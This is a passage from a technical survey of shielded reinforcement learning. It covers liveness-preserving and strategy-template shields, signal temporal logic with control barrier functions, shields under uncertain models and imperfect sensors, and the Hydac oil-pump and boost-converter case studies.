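Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the same logic for a robot that steers by distance sensors through an unknown environment. Before deployment, a solver checks that a safe action exists for every combination of sensor readings and shield memory contents. This check may not terminate for arbitrary rules about the past, but Kim and colleagues prove that it does if the current state and action fully determine the next values that the rules mention.

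The check found faults that testing missed. One version of the shield always had a safe action available during 500 test episodes, but the solver found situations in which it would have none.

To test the shield on a bad controller, Kim and colleagues ran a trained policy without its sensor data. The robot hit an obstacle in 78 per cent of episodes and reached its target in 22 per cent. A shield against collisions eliminated the crashes but raised the success rate only to 40 per cent, because the robot often oscillated in front of an obstacle until time ran out. Forbidding it to repeat an action in the same place within a set number of steps raised success to 47 per cent, and choosing the safe turn closest to the policy's own raised it to 69 per cent. About 1 per cent of these episodes ended in a collision, which they attributed to obstacles that the sensors missed. The rule against repetition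 is a safety property with a finite memory, which discourages one form of stalling but cannot guarantee that the robot reaches its target.

### Why forbidding actions is not enough

Suppose the small tank must repeatedly fill to level 6 or higher, $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}(\text{level} \ge 6)$, to rinse its upper wall. A controller that switches the pump on only at level 1, and off two steps later, never gets above level 5. The shield allows each of its actions, so the controller can postpone the rinse forever. Removing an action doesn't solve this, because switching off at level 4 is harmless any finite number of times, as long as the controller keeps the pump on at some later time.

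A shield can at least keep the goal within reach. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, start from formulas in which assumptions about the environment imply guarantees by the controller. Leaving out the conditions on the initial state, they have the form

$$\Bigl(\mathbf{G}\,\rho^{e} \wedge \bigwedge_i \mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,J^{e}_i\Bigr) \rightarrow \Bigl(\mathbf{G}\,\rho^{s} \wedge \bigwedge_j \mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,J^{s}_j\Bigr).$$

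The formulas $\rho^e$ and $\rho^s$ restrict single steps of the environment and the controller, and each $J$ is a condition that must hold infinitely often. The tank shows why the assumptions about the environment matter. With the pump off at level 5, the shield forbids switching it on, so if nobody draws water, the level stays at 5 forever. If water leaves infinitely often, the level eventually falls to 3. The controller can then switch the pump on, and keeping it on brings the level to 6 within three steps.

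Georgescu and colleagues' shield allows only actions that keep the system in the winning region of the whole formula. They prove that the goals then remain achievable from every state the system visits, but note that the shield does not force the system to achieve them. The shield therefore still permits the controller that stops at level 5.

### Strategy templates

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents shields that enforce the goals themselves. They cover all omega-regular specifications, a class of requirements on infinite runs that includes every formula of linear temporal logic. The shields gradually shift the action probabilities of a finished policy as the run gets longer.

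The shields use strategy templates, which *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023), by Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, introduced. A template describes infinitely many winning strategies with three kinds of condition on pairs of a state and an action:

- The controller never takes an unsafe action.
- It takes a co-live action only finitely often.
- If the run visits the states of a live group infinitely often, the controller also takes actions from that group infinitely often.

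For the tank, one live group consists of keeping the pump on at levels 4 and 5. Each time the controller does so, the level has a positive chance of reaching 6. Other live groups lead the system to these states.

At run time, the shield counts how often the controller has taken each co-live action, $n_a$, and how often the run has visited the states of each live group since the controller last took an action from it, $n_H$. If the policy gives action $a$ the probability $\mu(a)$, the shield assigns it the weight

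$$\mu''(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe},\\ \mu(a) - \gamma\, n_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live},\\ \mu(a) + \gamma\, n_H & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to live group } H, \end{cases}$$

and leaves all other actions unchanged. It sets negative weights to zero, rescales the rest so that they add up to 1, removes every action whose share is at most a threshold $\theta$, and rescales again. The enforcement parameter $\gamma$ (here not the discount factor) determines how fast the shield interferes, and an operator can change it while the system runs.

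Suppose a robot passes a junction where its policy continues working with probability 0.95 and turns towards the charger with probability 0.05. The robot is more likely than not to have turned after 14 visits without a shield, 9 visits with $\gamma = 0.01$, and 4 visits with $\gamma = 0.1$. The threshold $\theta$ eventually makes the turn certain. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\theta = 0.05$, the probability of continuing is $0.95/(1 + 0.1\,n_H)$, which falls to the threshold after 180 visits without a turn.

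Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy follows the template and therefore satisfies the specification from every winning state. Every run satisfies the specification if the synthesis treats the environment as an opponent. If it treats the environment as random, runs do so with probability 1, and *Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games* (2024) provides the templates. The tank needs the random version because an opponent could hold the level at 5.

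Both versions need only the list of possible transitions, not their probabilities. In the random version, however, an extra transition in the model can be harmful. If the model allows water to leave but in reality it never does, the shield waits for a fall that cannot happen. An abstraction must contain all real transitions to guarantee safety, and this kind of liveness argument also requires that the transitions it relies on exist in reality. Anand and colleagues leave abstractions that satisfy both conditions to future work.

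They also prove that if the specification can be satisfied from every state, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there are values of $\gamma$ and $\theta$ with which the policy loses less than $\varepsilon$ of its discounted reward. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a small $\gamma$ only delays the detours until rewards are heavily discounted. Delay does not help with the average reward over an infinite run. For that case, the theorem for "again and again" goals requires that the system can get from any state to any other. Under that condition, a policy that gives every action some probability would reach the goal infinitely often even without a shield, though perhaps very rarely, so the practical benefit of the shield is more frequent visits.

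Anand and colleagues generated 383 grid worlds with 5 to 13 cells per side and trained a robot in each to maximise its average reward. They then required the robot to visit a goal region repeatedly and counted its visits in 100,000 steps. They compared the shielded robot with one that made extra random moves, which also reaches the goal eventually. At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the goal much more often. Raising $\gamma$ increased the frequency of visits beyond the very low level that extra randomness could achieve, but it reduced the reward, and this loss grew faster when the goal was far from the rewarding cells.

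In a second test, the shield directed a simulated lunar lander to the landing pad. The lander had learned to touch down safely, but not necessarily on the pad. Anand and colleagues show recordings but give no success rates. They could not obtain the software of the most similar methods, so they compared their shield only with random exploration.

### Signal Temporal Logic

A requirement that a robot return to its charger again and again sets no deadline for each return, although the battery can run out. Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, attaches time intervals to the temporal operators and applies them to real-valued signals. Its basic statements compare a function of the signal with zero, as in $p(\mathbf{x}(t)) \ge 0$, where $p$ might be the radius of a charging area minus the robot's distance from its centre. At time $t$, $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$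 requires $\varphi$ to hold at some time between $t+a$ and $t+b$, and $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ requires it to hold throughout that interval. The formula $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\psi$ requires $\psi$ to hold at some time in the interval, and $\varphi$ to hold from $t$ until then.

STL, like linear temporal logic but unlike CPCTL, describes single runs. A formula whose intervals are all finite is a safety property, because the run up to a fixed time, called the formula's horizon, determines whether the formula holds.

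Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, enforce such formulas while a robot is still learning. One of their tasks is

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,210]}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,90]}\,(\text{charger}_1 \vee \text{charger}_2).$$

In a 300-step episode, the robot must reach one of two chargers within every 90-step window. The chargers move, and the robot observes their current positions and velocities but not their future paths.

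### Control barrier functions

Yüksel and colleagues do not divide the state space into cells. They use a control barrier function, which limits how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe set. Let the state follow $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$ with input $u$, and let $h$ be a differentiable function that is at least zero exactly on the safe set. It is a barrier function if every state has an available input with

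$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \bigl(f(x) + g(x)u\bigr) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0,$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The first term is the rate at which $h$ changes. So $h$ may fall quickly when it is large, more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all at zero. For a robot at distance $x$ from a wall, with $h(x) = x$ and $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, the rule permits an approach at 5 metres per second from 10 metres away, but only 1 metre per second from 2 metres away.

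For a deadline, the barrier function $b(x,t)$ also depends on time, and the inequality gains the term $\partial b/\partial t$. With a single target, Yüksel and colleagues use the time the robot has to spare:

$$b(x,t) = \tau - \frac{\text{distance} + v_{\max}\,\tau}{u_{\max} - d_{\max}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the time left, $v_{\max}$ the target's top speed, $u_{\max}$ the robot's top speed and $d_{\max}$ the strongest disturbance, such as wind. The formula assumes that the target flees at full speed until the deadline.

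A robot with top speed 1 and a disturbance of up to 0.1 must reach a charger that is 30 units away and can move at 0.3. With 60 steps left, the charger could end up 48 units away, and reaching it would take up to 53.3 steps, which leaves 6.7 to spare. If both stand still for ten steps, the spare time is gone and the robot has to leave at full speed. The barrier inequality makes it start earlier and more gently.

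With several tasks, an algorithm first looks for an order in which the robot can meet every deadline. Each task then gets its own function $b_i$, which subtracts the worst-case travel time through all earlier targets, and the smallest $b_i$ governs the robot. At each step the learner proposes an input $u^{RL}$, and a small optimisation finds the correction $u$ that minimises $\|u\|^2 + K\varepsilon$ subject to

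$$\dot{b} + \kappa\,b \ge -\varepsilon, \qquad \|u^{RL} + u\| \le u_{\max}.$$

The slack $\varepsilon \ge 0$ lets the optimisation have a solution even when the motors are too weak to satisfy the barrier inequality. The large constant $K$ heavily penalises slack. If the robot starts with $b \ge 0$, multiplying the inequality by $e^{\kappa t}$ and integrating shows that $b$ never falls below $-\varepsilon/\kappa$. Since $b$ is measured in time, the robot is at most $\varepsilon/\kappa$ steps late.

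This guarantee is weaker than that of a shield from a safety game. The theorem does not limit how large $\varepsilon$ can become. Its proof also assumes that the inequality holds along the robot's real path, but the optimisation accounts for the disturbance only by lowering the assumed top speed inside $b$.

The method assumes that the robot can move in any direction at once and that its input is its velocity ($\dot{x} = u + d$). A car, which has to turn first, would need a different estimate of travel time, and Yüksel and colleagues leave a full analysis of such systems to others. The barrier function requires a model of the robot, although the learner does not. Every episode must also start in a state from which the algorithm finds a feasible order of tasks. The supported formulas nest at most two temporal operators, whereas *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal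 Logic Tasks* (2025) aims to cover the whole logic.

In simulation, a robot learned to reach and monitor a fixed area while it carried out the recharging task. It satisfied the formula in 99.56 per cent of cases over the whole of training, which means about one failure in 227. The second task was harder:

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,60]}\mathbf{G}_{[0,10]}\,\text{target}_1 \wedge \mathbf{F}_{[150,180]}\mathbf{G}_{[0,10]}\,\text{target}_2 \wedge \mathbf{G}_{[0,190]}\mathbf{F}_{[0,110]}\,\text{charger}.$$

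The robot had to stay with each of two randomly moving targets for ten steps and visit a moving charger regularly. It succeeded in 95.2 per cent of cases. Yüksel and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to late arrivals, when the targets had drifted too far apart for the robot to reach them in time at its top speed. The learned policies also earned less reward than an unconstrained one, because the robot had to leave the area it was monitoring to make its visits.

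## What happens when the model is wrong or incomplete

Every guarantee so far depends on a model of the plant, whether a list of possible transitions, a table of probabilities or a robot's top speed. Ordinary faults can void such a guarantee, as the small tank shows:

- A worn outlet valve lets the level fall by 2 in one step. At level 2 with the pump off, the shield allows the pump to stay off, and the tank may run empty.
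- The pump reacts one step late. At level 6 the shield switches it off, but it runs for another step and the level may reach 8.
- The level sensor reads 1 too low. At level 6 with the pump running, the shield receives the value 5 and lets the pump run on, and again the level may reach 8.

In each case the plant does something the abstraction excludes, so the correctness theorem doesn't apply. Alexander Goodall and Francesco Belardinelli argue in *RECREG* that classical shields are reasonable only for known environments or simple specifications.

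A critic can also argue that a model good enough to prove safety is good enough to compute the whole controller, which would make the learner unnecessary. Conventional optimal control computes controllers this way. Model predictive control, for example, uses the model to optimise the next few steps at every decision.

The usual defense of shielding is that a safety model can be much coarser than a performance model. An optimal controller for the hot-water tank would need the heating cost at every level and the probability of each outflow, but the shield's model leaves out both. This defense is strongest where cost depends on things that don't affect safety, like the heater. It is weaker for a train that has to arrive quickly and stop in time, because both depend on the brakes and the slope of the track.

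### Proofs with unknown parameters

Trains are among the examples that Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use to test how much a coarse model costs. A train at position $x$ with speed $v$ must stop before point $e$. At least every $T$ seconds, its controller picks an acceleration $u$ between $-B$ and $A$. In a simplified form of their model, the train really accelerates at $u + \varphi$, where $\varphi$ is unknown. If $\bar\varphi$ is an upper bound on $\varphi$, the shield may allow $u$ when

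$$x + vT + \tfrac12(u+\bar\varphi)T^2 + \frac{(v+(u+\bar\varphi)T)^2}{2(B-\bar\varphi)} \le e .$$

The first three terms give the position after one more period, and the fraction is the braking distance from there. An expert proves once, before the train runs, that this condition keeps the train safe for every valid $\bar\varphi$. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that contain differential equations. While the train runs, the shield only plugs in the current $\bar\varphi$ and evaluates the formula.

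The bound $\bar\varphi$ strongly affects how much track the shield requires before it allows full acceleration. For a train at 20 m/s with $A = B = 1$ m/s² and $T = 1$ second, the shield requires 483 metres when $\bar\varphi = 0.5$ and 268 metres when $\bar\varphi = 0.1$.

The train tightens $\bar\varphi$ by measuring its own acceleration. If the measurements have normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of $n$ of them plus $z_\varepsilon\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is an upper bound with probability $1-\varepsilon$. For $\sigma = 0.3$ m/s² and $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, one measurement leaves a margin of 1.6 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver, while a hundred reduce it to 0.16 m/s². Each new bound uses up part of a fixed safety budget, and once the budget is gone, the train keeps the last bound.

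To prevent cherry-picking, the learner must choose which measurements to average without seeing their values, and it may not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle. The proved condition must also be monotone in the bounds, so that tightening them never turns a safe state into an unsafe one.

With a budget of $\varepsilon$, each run stays safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, from the first step of training. The theorem doesn't need a known model, but it assumes that the plant follows the stated equations for some fixed value of the unknowns and that the noise has the stated distribution. Brakes that wear out in service violate the assumption that the unknowns are fixed, and the bound still relies on measurements taken before the wear.

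Feng and colleagues compared the adaptive shield with a fixed shield that uses only the bounds known beforehand, and with no shield. The budget was $10^{-3}$ in total for the first task and $10^{-7}$ per episode for the others.

| Task | Crashes in training without a shield | Return without a shield | Return with adaptive shield | Return with fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
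| Train on varying tracks | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Neither shield allowed a crash in training or testing, so the coarse model was enough for safety. But on varying tracks, the train's return with the fixed shield was less than two-thirds of its return with the adaptive shield. The robot with the fixed shield never learned its task, because that shield had no way to find out where the bridge was and so could not let the robot cross the river.

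### Playing against every plausible probability

The train's equations were known up to a few parameters. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a finite model in which all the transition probabilities are unknown. They replace each probability distribution by a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of plausible ones, and an adversary picks the worst member at every step. The risk-allowance shield carries over with one change. If the learner picks action $a$ with probability $d(a)$ and assigns the allowance $b'(a,s')$ to each next state, its choice must satisfy

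$$\sum_a d(a)\,\sup_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,b'(a,s') \;\le\; b .$$

The sets come from samples, with one Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition probability.

The machine with two decisions shows why the intervals matter. Its fast mode fails with probability 0.1, and the bound on total failure is also 0.1. Suppose ten trials of the fast mode produce no failures, which happens 35 per cent of the time. A shield built on the point estimate of zero risk allows the fast mode at both decisions, so the machine can fail with probability 0.19. The 95 per cent interval extends to 0.31, so the robust shield lets the learner choose the fast mode at the first decision with probability at most 0.32. Choosing it that often uses up the failure bound, so the shield then rules out the fast mode at the second decision.

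No number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible, so the method assumes either that the possible transitions are known or that each has at least some known minimum probability. Under either assumption, the bound on failure holds for the real plant with the stated confidence, both during and after learning. As samples accumulate, the sets shrink, and under mild conditions the best return under the shield approaches the optimum for a known model.

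The experiments used two variants each of media streaming, the bomb grid and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action and 95 per cent overall confidence. The robust shields met the safety threshold throughout, and with many samples their returns approached those under a known model. Shields built on point estimates often failed to meet the threshold at small and moderate sample sizes. On a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples gave sets so wide that no robust shield existed. Each evaluation had only 15 episodes, too few to check a limit of a few per cent, so the case for safety rests mainly on the theorem.

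The samples have to cover every action in every state, including actions that the shield will later forbid, and few operators would allow that on a physical plant. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a simulator instead, and they note that it only has to simulate the safety-relevant part of the system. The shield then depends on the simulator being accurate.

### Falling back on a trusted controller

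When the dynamics are continuous and unknown, a shield can use a backup controller that is reliable in a small region. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) assumes that such a controller is given, together with an invariant set that the system never leaves under that controller, whatever the disturbances. For a pole on a cart, these could be a simple linear controller and a set of nearly upright positions.

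The rest of the dynamics comes from data. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that returns a prediction and a margin of uncertainty for every input, and the margin grows where data are scarce. For each action that the learner proposes, the shield works as follows:

1. It predicts the state after that action and after up to $N$ further steps under the backup controller. Each prediction is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability.
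2. It allows the action if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe set and the last one lies in the invariant set.
3. Otherwise it uses the backup controller for this step.

If each check is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon_t$, the whole run is safe with probability at least $1 - \sum_t \epsilon_t$. A tolerance of $10^{-4}$ per check over 1,000 steps gives a lower bound of 90 per cent. The theorem also assumes that the Gaussian process is well calibrated and that the predicted states are close to normally distributed. Calibration takes data, and violations occurred early in training. The guarantee therefore applies only after calibration, although learning may continue.

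On a navigation task with an awkwardly placed obstacle, the shielded robot earned an average return of 22.9 and was always safe at the end of training. PPO with an adaptive penalty earned 34.2 but was never safe. On Hopper, a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables, the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller kept the robot upright and earned it the full survival reward of 1,000. The method also needs an invariant set. For Hopper, Goodall and Belardinelli designed the backup controller from a numerical linearisation of the simulator, so the method still needs a model near the equilibrium.

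*RECREG*, by the same researchers, learns the backup policy too. It also covers every safety property whose violations a finite automaton can detect. In the game Seaquest, for example, a submarine that has picked up a diver must surface within 30 steps, and tracking this rule requires an automaton with 31 states. The backup policy learns to minimise the probability of reaching the automaton's error state. The shield allows an action at step $t$ if taking it and then following the backup policy has a risk below $\epsilon_t$, where the thresholds $\epsilon_t$ add up to at most $\epsilon$. The learner records a value of zero for each action that the shield rejects, so it doesn't keep proposing unsafe actions that seem to have high rewards.

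The theorem states that the total risk is then at most $\epsilon$, provided the backup policy's initial risk is below $\epsilon$. This condition looks too weak. Suppose that a run of $T$ steps starts with an unavoidable failure risk of $0.9\,\epsilon$, and that every later step offers an action whose risk is just under $\epsilon/T$. With $\epsilon_t = \epsilon/T$, the shield allows all of these actions, and the total risk comes close to $1.9\,\epsilon$. The bound is correct if the initial risk and the $\epsilon_t$ together sum to at most $\epsilon$.

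How the shield obtains the risks depends on what is known, and so does the guarantee:

- In exact mode the transition probabilities are known, and the bound applies from the start of training.
- In model-based mode the shield estimates them from visit counts. The bound then holds with a stated confidence once the learner has visited every state–action pair often enough.
- In model-free mode the shield learns the risks directly, and the guarantee holds only in the limit.

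The model-based and model-free modes also assume that an action's risk becomes apparent within a known number of steps $H$. The number of visits the theorem requires grows with $(H/\epsilon')^2$ times the number of states, where $\epsilon'$ is the tolerated error. For $H = 10$ and $\epsilon' = 0.01$, the squared term is already a million. Few learners will make that many visits, and the visits must include dangerous actions, so the theorem offers little protection until they are complete.

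In the small test environments, the learned modes still reached the desired safety probability in almost all cases, and most of the exceptions were in larger state spaces. Goodall and Belardinelli compared their method, in exact mode, with the 2025 risk-allowance shield. On a bomb grid with a required safety of 99 per cent, their method earned a reward of 26.3 and the risk-allowance shield earned 19.0. The risk-allowance shield has the stronger optimality theorem, but its learner has to choose an allowance for every possible next state, which is harder to optimise. Each method fell slightly short of its safety threshold on one of four tasks, within the margin of error.

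### Certifying a safe set from samples

A shield can also do without a backup controller if the data themselves show where the system can stay safe. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* does this for transition probabilities that are linear in known features $\phi(x,u)$ of the state and action. For any set $\Omega$ of states, the probability of landing in it is then

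$$\Pr(x' \in \Omega \mid x,u) = \langle \theta, \phi(x,u) \rangle$$

with an unknown vector $\theta$ that least squares can estimate. The method subtracts a margin that is large where there are few data. It keeps the states that have some action whose reduced estimate is still at least $1-\epsilon$, and repeats this with the smaller set until nothing changes. The procedure resembles the computation of the winning region, with a confidence bound in place of a list of successors.

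A test on fresh data then certifies the final safe set with a stated confidence, such as 95 per cent, but that confidence applies to only one certificate. If the shield is updated twenty times during learning, at least one certificate may well be wrong, and the theory doesn't yet account for repeated updates. Learning also has to start inside a safe set that someone supplies in advance.

The experiment used a car that must build up momentum to climb a hill without leaving a range of positions and speeds. With deep Q-learning, 9 of 30 training runs were free of violations without the shield, and all 30 were with it. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28. With SARSA, another learning algorithm, the shield had the same effect on safety, but the number of runs that reached the goal fell from 23 to 20.

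These runs are evidence for the method in practice but not for the theorem, because the linear assumption fails here. The car moves deterministically, so the probability of landing in a given set jumps from 0 to 1 as the starting state changes, and no finite combination of smooth features can reproduce such a jump.

### When sensors do not show the state

A designer can model a faulty sensor with a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which specifies the observations each state may produce. The controller receives only the observations. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues use a shield that tracks the set of states consistent with all observations and actions so far. Suppose the small tank's sensor may be off by 1 in either direction, so a reading of 5 means the level is 4, 5 or 6. If the level was 3 or 4 one step ago and the pump has been off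 since, it cannot have risen, so it must be 4.

The shield allows an action only if a safe policy still exists for every set of states that may result. Checking each state separately would be too weak, because the controller must later choose one action that is safe in every state it might be in.

The model does not need probabilities. If the specification only lists states to avoid, a model that contains every real transition is enough to guarantee safety from the first episode. If the specification also requires the agent to reach a goal, the model's transitions must match the real ones exactly, because the argument that the agent will reach the goal relies on the modelled transitions being possible.

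Carr and colleagues tested six tasks on small grids. In the task with fixed obstacles, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it never crashed and reached the goal after about 47 steps. Without a shield, a deep Q-learning agent that was unsure of its position preferred a move that could end in a collision, because its average value was high. The shield keeps an agent away from danger but does not guide it towards its goal. In a task with a pursuer, an agent moving at random reached the exit only 8 per cent of the time with the shield, against about 1 per cent without it.

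A shield can use sets of possible states when the sensor's largest error is known, but a neural network that estimates a position from camera images has no known limit on its error. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which turns each estimate into a set that contains the true state with a chosen probability, based on labelled test data. The shield allows an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. This bounds the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps without a precise model of the camera or the network, but it assumes that the test data resemble what the sensor meets in operation. A camera lens that gets dirty after testing violates this assumption. In a case study, this shield made unsafe states less likely than one that assumed perfect perception. However, the system can reach states in which the shield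 allows no action, which can also happen with probabilistic shields under perfect perception. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem with models that give ranges of probabilities.

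## Oil pumps and power converters

Two of the five models in the 2023 study by Brorholt and colleagues come from industry: Hydac's oil pump and a boost converter, a circuit that raises voltage. The pump is a useful test for shielded learning because other researchers had already built controllers for it and proved them safe.

### The pump and its cycle

Hydac's accumulator holds oil and a fixed amount of gas. While the pump is on, it adds 2.2 litres per second. After each switch it must keep its new setting for at least two seconds. The machine draws oil in a cycle that repeats every 20 seconds:

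| Seconds | 0–2 | 2–4 | 4–8 | 8–10 | 10–12 | 12–14 | 14–16 | 16–18 | 18–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litres per second | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

One cycle uses 14.2 litres, which the pump delivers in about six and a half seconds. Every nonzero rate can deviate by 0.1 litres per second, so a cycle may use up to a litre more or less. The controller has to keep the volume between 4.9 and 25.1 litres and the average volume as low as possible.

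Whether a switch is safe depends on the time within the cycle. If the controller turns the pump off at second 10, it cannot turn the pump on again before second 12, and the machine may draw 5.2 litres before then. The switch is therefore safe only if the accumulator holds at least 10.1 litres. Turning the pump off at second 4 is safe even when the volume is just above the minimum, because the machine draws nothing until second 8.

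### Hydac's controllers and the 2009 synthesis

The simpler of Hydac's own two controllers was the Bang-Bang controller, which has two thresholds. Cassez and colleagues set them at 5.76 and 25.04 litres. The lower threshold is the 4.9-litre minimum plus a reserve of 0.8 litres for the peak and 0.06 litres for the volume sensor's error. The upper threshold is the maximum minus the same error.

In *Timed Controller Synthesis*, Cassez, Larsen and colleagues explain that the Smart controller runs the Bang-Bang controller for one cycle and records the pressure every 10 milliseconds. It uses these values to calculate when to switch the pump in the next cycle, and repeats this every cycle. If the pressure leaves a set range, the Bang-Bang controller takes over again. An exact model would need at least 2,000 discrete locations just to store the measurements, which is too many for PHAVer, a tool that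 verifies hybrid systems.

Cassez and colleagues therefore checked the fixed timetable that the Smart controller settles into when consumption has no noise. It runs the pump for 6.45 seconds per cycle, just enough to replace the nominal 14.2 litres. If the machine draws an extra litre every cycle, a fixed timetable never replaces it, and the volume eventually falls below the minimum. The real controller measures and adjusts, so this result does not show whether it is safe.

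Their own solution, from 2009, used three tools:

1. Uppaal Tiga computed the controller from a game that covers one cycle, with time in steps of one second or half a second and volume in tenths of a litre. The controller reads the volume once, at the start of the cycle, and then chooses the times of at most two pump activations. The researchers looked for a stable interval $[V_1, V_2]$. From any starting volume in it, the controller can keep the volume between 5 and 25 litres whatever the noise, and end the cycle in $[V_1 + m, V_2 - m]$, where $m$ is a safety margin. The next cycle then starts inside the interval again, so the argument covers any number of cycles. Among all stable intervals they took the one with the lowest worst-case volume.
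2. PHAVer checked the result in continuous time. This step was necessary because rounding changes the options of both players, so a strategy that wins the rounded game may lose the real one. The check allowed for noise in consumption, an error of 0.06 litres in the volume reading and an error of 0.01 seconds in each switch.
3. Simulink, a simulation program, estimated the average volume over ten cycles with random noise.

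The published check covers the controller with half-second steps and a margin of 0.4 litres. This controller consists of 14 timetables, one for each range of starting volumes. In PHAVer's analysis, the volume stayed between 4.97 and 11.85 litres and always returned to the stable interval of 5.1 to 8.9 litres.

| Controller | Average volume in simulation | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bang-Bang | 13.45 litres | proved |
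| Smart | 11.16 litres | open |
| Synthesised, margin 0.4 litres | 7.64 litres | proved |
| Synthesised, margin 0.1 litres | 7.44 litres | no published check |

Cassez and colleagues report that the version with the smaller margin improves on the Smart controller by 33 per cent and on the Bang-Bang controller by 45 per cent. For the version with the published proof, the improvements are 32 and 43 per cent.

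The Bang-Bang controller is also a weak baseline, because nothing in the problem requires it to fill the accumulator to 25 litres. With an upper threshold of 11 litres, enough oil remains after two seconds without the pump to restart it safely. A hand calculation with the nominal rates gives this version an average of about 8.5 litres, with one pump activation per cycle. Most of the 45 per cent would then come from lowering one threshold, and synthesis would add about 12 per cent.

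Later work removed the rounding of time. Zhao, Zhan and colleagues (2012), in *A "Hybrid" Approach for Synthesizing Optimal Controllers of Hybrid Systems*, wrote the whole problem as a logical formula. Let $u$ be the switching times, $D(u)$ the condition that they are safe, and $g(u)$ the average volume they produce. Then

$$\exists u\,\bigl(D(u) \wedge g(u) \le z\bigr) \iff z \ge c,$$

where $c$ is the lowest average that any safe choice achieves. An algebraic procedure eliminates $u$ from the left side and leaves the inequality on the right, from which one can read off $c$. The full problem also has to cover every starting volume and choose the stable interval, which makes the formula much harder to solve. The method therefore tries a finite set of values for the outermost choice and solves the rest exactly. Zhao and colleagues also allowed a third pump activation per cycle. They improved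 on the 2009 results by up to 7.5 per cent.

None of these synthesised controllers ran on a real accumulator. They were compared with Hydac's own controllers in simulation, using a specification and Simulink models that Hydac supplied. Zhao and colleagues write that Hydac was using both of its controllers, but Cassez and colleagues write only that it had considered them.

### Shielded learning for the pump

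The 2009 controllers read the oil volume once per cycle. The controller in the 2023 study observes the state and chooses an action at short, regular intervals, using reinforcement learning to select among the actions the shield allows. Brorholt and colleagues computed the shield by sampling transitions between grid cells.

| Cell width | Cells | Samples per dimension | Computing time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
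| 0.2 | 280,000 | 2 | 3 min 7 s | initial state counted as unsafe |
| 0.1 | 1.1 million | 2 | 32 min 15 s | shield |
| 0.1 | 1.1 million | 3 | 1 h 37 min | shield |
| 0.1 | 1.1 million | 4 | 5 h 23 min | shield |

The pump model took the longest because it has the most dimensions. While the pump is on, the shield forbids switching it off if the volume is low, because the pump would then have to stay off for two seconds. If the volume is high, the shield forces the pump off, but only at the last moment.

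A controller that chose actions at random completed a million runs without a violation under each shield on the finer grid. This implies, with 99 per cent confidence, that a run is safe with a probability of at least 99.9995 per cent. If each run lasted 120 seconds, as in the cost comparison, a million runs add up to almost four years of pumping.

Brorholt and colleagues measured cost as the volume accumulated over 120 seconds. They chart the costs and state only the ranking in the text. As in the other models, unshielded learners with low penalties had the lowest costs but were unsafe, and a pre-shield led to lower costs than a post-shield. The conflict between cost and safety is especially sharp for the pump because an empty accumulator has zero cost. An unshielded learner can therefore lower its cost by letting the volume fall below 4.9 litres, and a post-shield has to correct a policy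 that learned to do so.

The study does not compare the learned controller with those of 2009 and 2012, although a simulation would be enough to do so. An average of 7.44 litres corresponds to about 893 litre-seconds over 120 seconds. The learned controller can react to noise in the middle of a cycle, which may let it keep less oil, but the older one has a proof in continuous time. Without the comparison, it is unclear what the learner gains in exchange for the weaker guarantee. The learned pump controller ran only in simulation.

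### The boost converter

The converter turns an input of 10 volts into an output of 15 volts. Its controller switches between storing energy in a coil and releasing it to the output, where a capacitor smooths the voltage. In the idealised textbook circuit, with coil current $i$, output voltage $v$, inductance $L$, capacitance $C$ and load resistance $R$, the equations are

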